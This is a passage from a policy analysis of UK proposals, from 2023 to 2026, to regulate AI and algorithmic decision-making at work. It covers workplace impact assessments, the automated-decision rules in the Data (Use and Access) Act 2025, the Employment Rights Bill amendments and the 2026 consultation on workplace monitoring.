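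This answers Monaghan well because it avoids arguments about whether losing a job is serious enough. It is also much narrower than IFOW's request to regulators the year before for an external audit of any system that might affect the quality of work. Thomas cited Japan's AI strategy, the California Privacy Rights Act and Canada's directive on automated decisions to show that other countries treated work separately. She said the Canadian directive had been introduced the previous week and extended to work, but it dates from 2019, and the recent change extended it to federal departments' internal decisions, such as those about their own staff. It doesn't bind private employers, so it is a weak precedent for a duty on all of them.

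Above the threshold, an employer would have to tell people in advance what AI it was using, how and why. This is stronger than notice after a decision, because workers could ask about a target before anyone lost a job over it. Thomas also wanted consultation throughout a system's design, development and deployment, and monitoring afterwards, because AI changes and some of its effects cannot be predicted.

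The model centred on a separate duty to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Thomas wanted to keep the data protection elements of existing assessments and add equality of opportunity and differences in outcome, such as who gets promoted or receives benefits. She said the Bill "does nudge in that direction" by referring to an assessment in general terms, and asked MPs to specify that workplace assessments should cover these matters and the effects on jobs.

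Rupa Huq, a Labour MP, asked how to stop algorithms from repeating existing biases. Thomas proposed a technical bias audit alongside a wider equality impact assessment. An audit measures whether the system treats groups differently, and the wider assessment can cover why it does and whether the job itself needs to change. To audit by ethnicity or disability, an employer needs sensitive data about its staff. Ministers planned regulations to let organisations use such data to look for bias, with safeguards, according to Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*. Thomas wanted to go further and require employers to look for it.

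Employers would then have to take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the harm and promote the benefits. Thomas suggested that, when choosing these steps, they should at least consider the desirability of reducing inequality, as public bodies sometimes must. She said a full version of that public duty might have to be built up over time in the private sector. An employer could comply with a duty to consider inequality by thinking about it and deciding that it would cost too much to remove, so any reduction would depend mainly on the duty to mitigate harm.

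### How an assessment works in practice

Thomas had already helped to write a detailed procedure. IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023), published on 28 March, names her as an author with Abigail Gilbert, Gwendolin Barnard and Stephanie Shier. IFOW describes the process in IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an institutional case study on the government's website:

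1. Before buying a system, the employer asks the supplier a set of questions about it. An employer that builds its own system records its design choices.
2. The employer obtains a technical audit that describes the system clearly enough for workers to scrutinise it.
3. It uses this information to decide whether a full assessment would be proportionate.
4. If it goes ahead, it documents how it involved the workforce, assesses the risks before deployment, chooses ways to reduce them and arranges for monitoring.
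5. A workplace forum of accountable managers and worker representatives keeps checking the system in use and gives people somewhere to challenge it.

IFOW designed the process for systems that make or inform decisions about hiring, pay, promotion, work allocation, performance or discipline. Because it includes systems that only inform decisions, the assessment would still apply where a manager's involvement took a decision outside Article 22 or clause 11.

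The published process is more flexible than what Thomas proposed to MPs. An employer can decide at the third step that a full assessment isn't worth doing, while under her threshold an assessment would be compulsory for any system that affects hiring or dismissal. *GWAIA* (Gilbert, Thomas and Brewin, 2024) adapts the process for unions and other workplace representatives, with separate guidance on using it in collective bargaining.

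### An invented warehouse

An invented example shows what difference the duties could make. Suppose a warehouse employs 200 people, 40 of them over 50. Software compares each worker's speed with a target and flags 10 for dismissal. Six are among the 40 older workers (15%) and four are among the other 160 (2.5%), so an older worker is six times as likely to be flagged.

If age made no difference, six or more of the ten would be older workers by chance only about once in 200 times. The employer should therefore investigate, although the figures don't prove unlawful discrimination. Equality law allows an employer to defend a rule that disadvantages an age group if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

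Under Article 22, the warehouse would have needed one of the exceptions to let the software dismiss these people. If it relied on contract or consent, each of the ten could ask for a human to review their case. Article 22 would not apply if a manager had already considered the flags properly. The warehouse would probably have needed a data protection impact assessment before it started, and a careful one might have revealed the risk to older workers. But the law didn't specifically require the warehouse to compare results by age or publish them.

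Clause 11 would have made it easier to automate the decision. The stricter rules for special category data would not have helped, because they do not cover age. The ten workers would have had the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If all ten had used these rights, a manager would have looked up each person's speed, found it was below the target and confirmed the dismissal. Every review could have been accurate, and nobody would have noticed the sixfold difference.

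Workers can't detect this difference from individual notices, because it appears only in the results for all 200 workers. Even if the ten who were dismissed compared notes and saw that six of them were over 50, they would need to know that only a fifth of the workforce was that old to recognise that six was disproportionate. The employer has this information, but the dismissed workers usually don't. The warehouse could also tell all 200 people in advance exactly how it set the target without anyone being able to work out that older staff would miss it six times as often.

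The system clearly meets the threshold in Thomas's model because it affects termination. The warehouse would have to test the software before using it, perhaps on the previous year's records, and compare the results by age. It would then have to ask why the rates were 15% and 2.5%. During consultation, older staff might explain that supervisors ask them to train new recruits, and that the software counts this time as idle. The warehouse could then credit the training time and repeat the test, and monitoring would show whether the gap came back.

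However, the audit would work only if it used a sensible measure. An auditor might apply the American four-fifths rule to the share of workers who keep their jobs, which is 85% for the older group and 97.5% for the others. The system would then pass, because the lower rate is 87% of the higher one, even though older workers were six times as likely to face dismissal. Thomas did not tell MPs which measure an audit should use or how large a difference should require action. IFOW acknowledges in its case study that its guidance doesn't specify how to choose a good technical auditor.

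### What the model leaves undefined

The most obvious gap is the meaning of "significant" impact. A new rota system might move shifts by half an hour, which could be trivial for one worker and make childcare impossible for another. Thomas didn't say who would decide whether this was significant, or whether an employer should add up small effects on many people. The part of the threshold that always applies is too broad. It would cover ordinary payroll software because that affects pay, but an algorithmic impact assessment of a program that multiplies hours by a wage would be a waste of effort. Legislation would need a definition that covers software which evaluates people and leaves out simple calculators.

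Thomas also didn't say whether an employer would have to consult a union, elected representatives or everyone affected, or what would happen if those consulted objected. Presumably the employer could still go ahead, since she asked for consultation and not a veto.

Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether employees would have the information they needed to appeal against automated decisions and take them to a tribunal. Thomas replied that existing employment law helped in places but was unclear, and she didn't say whether workers could enforce the duties she proposed at a tribunal. She had told Huq earlier that regulators could be given more resources and extra powers to investigate systems and redress what they found, and that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could issue guidance on work across all sectors. But she didn't name a penalty or a lead regulator. She also didn't say whether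 a dismissal would be unfair if the employer had skipped the assessment, which might matter most to someone who had lost a job.

The ICO would be a natural choice to enforce the duties, but it was already stretched. Its deputy chief executive, Paul Arnold, told MPs that having to investigate every complaint made it harder to put resources where they would do most good. The Bill would have eased that burden, but enforcing new duties on every employer using AI to hire or dismiss people would have given the ICO more work.

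Thomas gave MPs no estimate of what her duties would cost and proposed no exemption for small firms. A café that used a shortlisting tool to hire one waiter would owe the same duties as Amazon, because it would be affecting access to work. She said steps to mitigate harm should be "reasonable and proportionate", which might allow the café to do less, but she did not apply the phrase to assessments or say how short one could be. Exempting firms based on size alone would be a poor solution, since a bad tool harms the applicants it rejects just as much when the employer is small.

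Small firms also depend on their suppliers. The café can't audit software it rents online unless the supplier discloses how it works. IFOW recognises in its case study that suppliers' disclosure practices limit what employers can do, and hopes responsible buyers will push suppliers to improve. Large employers might manage that, but a café has almost no bargaining power. The law could instead require suppliers to test their products and share the results, so that thousands of customers don't each pay for the same audit. Thomas didn't propose this to the committee, but small firms would find it hard to meet the duties she proposed without it.

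Some of these gaps were inevitable in so short a session. IFOW was also helping Labour prepare amendment 121, and IFOW's *Digital Information Principles at Work* describes the amendment's workplace principles.

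## What happened to the proposals, 2023 to 2026

### Amendment 121 and the loss of the 2023 Bill

Stephanie Peacock moved amendment 121 for Labour in the Public Bill Committee in May 2023. IFOW had developed it with her party's shadow culture and digital team, and it would have added ten "digital information principles at work" to the Bill:

1. People should have a fair, inclusive and trustworthy digital environment at work.
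2. Algorithmic systems should make work better and should not be a means of surveillance, and workers should have a part in designing and using them.
3. To protect people from unsafe, unaccountable or ineffective systems, there should be advance assessment of the effects on individuals and groups, then monitoring and proportionate action.
4. Systems should not harm workers' health or integrity.
5. Workers and their representatives should always know when, how and why an employer is using a system, and what it may do to them or their work.
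6. Employers should consult them before and during the use of any system that may significantly affect work or people.
7. Workers should control their own data and the digital information that employers collect about them.
8. Where a system may have significant effects, workers should be able to reach a human, get a review and obtain redress, with a written explanation of any decision.
9. Workers should be able to use their data and digital technology to contact each other and organise for better conditions.
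10. Workers should have support to build the skills they need when their work changes.

Principles 3, 5 and 6 contain most of what Thomas had asked the committee for, but the amendment would not have required any employer to follow them. It would only have required ministers to have regard to the principles when making regulations about automated decisions under Article 22D. A minister who wanted to rule that a supervisor's quick check counted as meaningful involvement would have had to consider principle 8, but could still have made the rule. If ministers had made no regulations, the principles would have had no legal effect.

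Sir John Whittingdale, the minister for data, supported the spirit of the principles but replied that technology at work also involved human rights, health and safety and employment law, so data protection was only part of the answer. This is a fair point about where the rules should go, since principle 4 belongs in health and safety law and principle 9 in trade union law, but it is a poor reason to do nothing. Chi Onwurah answered that he seemed to be arguing for wider legislation to protect rights he agreed with, and asked when and where it would appear. His government introduced no such legislation before it left office.

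In June the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) used the principles as the briefing for a meeting of the APPG it supports, whose co-chairs were a Conservative MP and a Labour peer. Labour tabled the principles again when the Bill returned to the Commons in November 2023, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch tabled them for the Lords committee stage. IFOW also supported cross-party amendments that would have written workplace algorithmic impact assessments into the Bill. These amendments were much closer to what Thomas had proposed.

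None of these attempts changed the law. Peers were still considering the Bill when Rishi Sunak called a general election for July 2024. Parliament closed two days after his announcement, and the Bill, including clause 11, was lost.

### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Labour won the election and that autumn introduced its own data bill, which became law in June 2025. The bill left out the 2023 Bill's plan to replace data protection impact assessments with something simpler, but kept the change to automated decisions that Thomas had opposed, with the same four new articles. The strict rules therefore now cover only automated decisions that use special category data.

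In its impact assessment, the government accepted that full automation could lead to discrimination, and relied on the rules for special category data to reduce the risk. The legal charity Public Law Project replied in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that other data can stand in for special category data. In 2020 an algorithm lowered the exam results of disadvantaged students in England without using any sensitive data. A hiring tool that scores applicants by postcode could disadvantage an ethnic group in the same way.

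Baroness Jones, by then the minister taking the Bill through the Lords, told peers that the clause was meant to "make sure that there is meaningful human involvement". The Act's definition of a solely automated decision makes it harder for an employer to rely on a manager who approves whatever the computer proposes. But if a tribunal or regulator finds that the manager's involvement was a sham, the employer has usually broken no rule by automating the decision and only has to give the worker the safeguards. As Public Law Project pointed out, the definition therefore does little to keep humans involved in decisions that use ordinary data.

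The Act also kept ministers' power to decide what counts as meaningful. In opposition, Jones had tabled an amendment requiring the reviewer to have the competence, training and authority to change the decision and to understand the data. Her own Bill contained no such minimum. It would have been useful, because a manager reviewing a decision may not understand the software, may have thirty seconds for each case, or may tend to trust the computer. In a related case in December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. British courts don't have to follow that ruling, but the reasoning would fit an employer that interviews only the applicants whom a supplier's software ranks highest.

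The new articles were in force by July 2026, when the UK government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) described them as part of the UK GDPR. According to the paper, the Information Commissioner's Office had recently updated its guidance on automated decisions to clarify what counts as "meaningful" involvement. The TUC welcomed the update. The guidance should help careful employers, but it can't restore the general restriction that Parliament removed.

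The Act does not fully meet any of the duties Thomas proposed in 2023:

| What Thomas asked for | Under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold specific to work | Absent | One general test, a legal or similarly significant effect, applies to decisions of every kind. |
| Stronger human involvement | Partly met | Workers can obtain human intervention after a solely automated decision, but employers can automate more decisions than before. |
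| Information in advance | Partly met | Employers must give information about significant solely automated decisions. The safeguards don't cover software that only advises a manager. |
| Consultation throughout | Absent | Article 35 still tells employers to seek people's views "where appropriate", and the Act adds nothing to it. |
| An algorithmic impact assessment | Absent | Employers must still assess high-risk uses of data, but have no specific duty to assess job quality or compare results between groups. |
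| Monitoring and steps to reduce harm | Absent | Employers must review a data protection assessment if the risk changes, but need not monitor wider effects on work. |

Even the information duty is weaker than it looks in the table. Public Law Project warned that the new wording was less clear than the old law about when organisations must notify someone, and might let them just publish a general notice online. An applicant would then have to find the notice and work out that it applied to her rejection. Thomas had wanted employers to explain their systems to workers beforehand, and a general notice would not do that if workers never read it.

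The best case for the Act is that automation can make decisions quicker and more consistent. The trade association techUK argued in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) that consistent decisions are easier to review and improve, and quoted the ICO's view that the reform "strikes a good balance". Decisions are easier to review in a warehouse where software applies one standard to everyone, because the employer can check that standard for bias, but the employer can also choose not to. Most of techUK's examples concern fraud, customer service and public administration, and it accepted that AI could amplify existing inequalities and that human review of significant decisions is essential.

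### The Employment Rights Bill

Labour's other chance to legislate was the Employment Rights Bill, which was going through Parliament at the same time. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed amendments 148, 149 and 150 to the bill in June 2025. IFOW's research shaped these amendments, according to its *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025). A probing amendment is mainly meant to make ministers explain their position, and its supporters rarely expect to win a vote.

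Amendment 149 would have required an employer to carry out a "workplace AI risk and impact assessment" before developing or introducing any AI system that might have significant effects on employment rights and conditions, including access to work, pay, contractual terms and health. The employer would have had to record the system's purpose and the measures it used, identify the risks and say how it would reduce them. It would have had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and sooner if the system changed substantially or unexpected risks appeared. Amendment 150 would have required the employer to consult the people likely to be affected and their representatives.

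This is recognisably the model Thomas described in 2023, with some gaps filled. She had not named a lead regulator, but the amendment gave the Fair Work Agency, the new enforcement body for employment rights, six months to issue guidance on carrying out, disclosing and enforcing assessments. The yearly review also set a definite minimum for monitoring by employers. But a yearly assessment would have been expensive for a small café, and Clement-Jones mentioned no exemption for small firms.

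The definition of AI in amendment 148 had a serious flaw. It covered systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it might leave out a program that compares each worker's speed with a fixed target and flags the slowest for dismissal, because a simple comparison may not count as inference. It sensibly left out payroll software that only multiplies hours by a wage, which Thomas's 2023 threshold would have caught. Clement-Jones quoted a broader summary to peers, "an engineered system generating outputs from inputs using algorithmic techniques", which would bring the payroll software back in. A law about work should depend much more on what the software does to people than on whether it technically counts as AI.

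Baroness Jones replied for the government that data protection law already required employers to tell workers about significant decisions based solely on automation, and that the data bill would add safeguards. This didn't address systems that advise a human manager, which the amendments would also have covered. She gave a better reason when she said that ministers had left AI and monitoring out of the Employment Rights Bill because the technology was new and they wanted to consult properly on all the options. She promised that IFOW would be welcome to contribute. The year before, in opposition, she had been ready to put IFOW's principles into law, but those would have bound only ministers, and a duty on every employer needs more preparation.

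The Bill became the Employment Rights Act 2025 without the assessments or the duty to consult. The TUC was still asking for workplace AI impact assessments in its written evidence to the Business and Trade Committee in 2026.

### The promised AI bill and the Growth Lab

Labour had also promised in 2024 to legislate on AI itself, but its plan concerned companies that develop the most powerful models. Even if the government had kept to its timetable, the bill would probably have done little about employers that buy shortlisting tools. IFOW's *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (December 2025) described the bill as "postponed indefinitely".

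The AI Growth Lab was the government's plan for a sandbox, a supervised trial in which regulators change or suspend some rules so that companies can test AI products. IFOW welcomed the government's intention to exclude employment law from these changes, but suggested that the Lab could also test rules that don't exist yet, such as a duty to share more information inside firms. This was a clever use of a deregulatory scheme, because a trial could show how much an impact assessment costs and whether it finds problems. Nobody had given Parliament good evidence on either.

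IFOW proposed its own Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment as a possible basis for the trials, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also wanted companies in the Lab to waive intellectual property protections that would stop the Lab from inspecting their systems. Information from these inspections would be valuable, since IFOW reported that 53% of businesses rely entirely on AI tools from other companies. But suppliers with valuable software might decline to take part, and the trials would attract the companies with the least to hide.

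IFOW also said that the law on redundancy consultation might discourage employers from discussing work redesign early on. A manager may fear that talking openly about how jobs might change will count as starting a redundancy process. IFOW suggested reviewing this under suitable conditions. If a duty to consult begins at the wrong moment, it can delay the conversations it is meant to encourage, and a new duty on AI would need to avoid this.

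A year later there was still no AI bill. In October, Breese reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On 30 November the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later, Business Quarter reported that ministers would seek common international safeguards during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing dedicated legislation at home (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

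The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its examples of harm included systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties on developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. Duties on developers would help the small employers that could not audit rented software under Thomas's 2023 model.

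### What Thomas said in July 2026

Thomas discussed regulation again before the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. Justin Madders asked whether the current rules could deal with software that filters applicants, allocates tasks, sets pay and selects people for redundancy. Baroness Lane-Fox called transparency "entry level", and Thomas agreed. She said there were gaps "perhaps between the Employment Rights Act and the data Act" and suggested that a different, overarching law might be needed. It would be designed to anticipate problems and would require more information sharing and consultation, starting with AI developers and continuing through every stage of a person's job. It could be based on principles, develop over time and sit alongside guidance for particular sectors and regulators.

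Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC gave an example of the gap, though she didn't. Some workers in factories and logistics have to wear cameras that collect data for training robots. Filming someone doesn't by itself trigger the safeguards for automated decisions, because the employer may not be deciding anything about that person. The Employment Rights Act doesn't require the employer to consult on AI or share any gains. Other data protection rules apply to the footage, but they weren't designed to settle who should benefit when a company turns a worker's skill into software.

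Her emphasis had changed since 2023, when she gave MPs a definite threshold and a list of duties to add to a bill already before them. In 2026 she described a new law in general terms, using "perhaps" and "may" several times, and didn't mention impact assessments. She also told MPs not to be afraid of guidance and incentives, which are easier for a government to accept.

This was partly a return to an older view, since Thomas had called for a regime based on principles in 2021. One short answer doesn't show that she had abandoned the details, and IFOW had supported a very specific duty only a year earlier. No suitable bill was left to amend, so it made sense to talk about a longer project. But the 2026 proposal is harder to assess because she didn't say who would have to obey the principles or which duties would come first. An employer could not tell from it whether a particular shortlisting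 tool would need an assessment.

### Existing rules or a statutory floor

Lane-Fox, who had just stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce, wanted the government to use its existing rules better before adding more. She told the Business and Trade Committee that she still imagined a small firm on her shoulder saying "don't make us do more stuff". Many such firms felt overwhelmed by costs and regulation. The chambers had once found that 84% of small and medium-sized businesses didn't know what to do about AI, though she said the figure had since fallen to 64% or lower. Businesses in that position will struggle to write a good assessment of the AI they use.

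She was open to some regulation. She called the opacity of algorithms unhelpful and thought job applicants should be able to understand how employers use their CVs. Her argument is strongest against duties that mostly produce paperwork for small firms. Better enforcement would also help where employers ignore existing rules, which is a reason to limit new duties to serious gaps.

Cantwell-Corn argued for a legal minimum because a logistics company that treats its drivers well can lose business to one that uses software to push them harder. In written evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, he called for the TUC's model law, which includes impact assessments, human oversight of high-risk decisions and stronger data rights. He also wanted to extend statutory collective bargaining to new technology. By his figures, though, collective bargaining covers only 13% of private-sector workers,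 so bargaining alone would leave out most of the private sector.

The TUC's evidence about Uber shows why transparency may not be enough. The TUC cited Oxford research on Uber's move to algorithmic pay in 2023, after which drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 and Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Other changes may explain part of the fall in income. But a driver who understood the algorithm would still have to accept its rate or stop driving, which is why Cantwell-Corn wanted to ban this kind of pay.

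His competition argument is in tension with Thomas's claim that involving workers improves results. If involvement reliably made firms more productive, good employers would tend to outcompete others and a legal minimum would matter less. Both can be right if involvement is profitable when a firm redesigns skilled work, while tight control is profitable when it needs fast, repetitive work from people who are easy to replace. The legal minimum would then matter most in warehouses and delivery, where employers have the least commercial reason to consult workers.

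### The monitoring consultation and the committee's report

The government opened the consultation that Jones had promised on the day Thomas gave her evidence. It covers digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers or make decisions with it, whether or not they use AI, so a program that only compares speeds with a target would be included. The government asked whether there should be further intervention and whether that should have legal force.

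It is uncertain how many employers monitor their staff. The UK government compared a 2025 survey of managers, in which one in three organisations actively monitored digital activity, with 2023 ICO research, in which the figure was one in five employers. The two surveys may not have measured the same thing, and other estimates range from 20% to 85%. A rise in monitoring is plausible, but its size is unknown.

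*Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), by the law firm BDBF, describes options ranging from guidance or a statutory code to a legal duty to consult workers before introducing certain technologies. An employer that broke the duty could face protective awards, which are tribunal-ordered payments to staff who should have been consulted. This would be a real penalty, which Thomas's 2023 proposals lacked. Littler, another law firm, called the consultation the first significant step towards Labour's promises on workplace surveillance. The measures are not part of the Employment Rights Act, as Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* confirms, so a new duty would need further legislation.

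In *Make Work Pay*, its response of 28 September, the TUC reminded ministers that Labour had promised "consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement". It cited a survey of 7,500 members of the Prospect union, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey dates from 2020 and covers one union, but it suggests that many employers won't consult well unless they have to. A duty to consult would still not make employers compare their software's results by age or ethnicity, as Thomas's proposed impact assessment would have.

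The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. A search in early December found no government response, and *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still treated the question as open on 3 December.

MPs had not reported on AI and the workforce either. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, which heard Thomas in July, had said that members would write their report over the summer, but the committee's inquiry page listed no report on 6 November. By then the committee had a wider remit and a new name, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In October, after hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, it announced a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

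That inquiry's first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It drew on some evidence from the workforce inquiry but was mainly about the most advanced AI models. The MPs recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies. Such rights might eventually help people at work, and the committee plans further reports.
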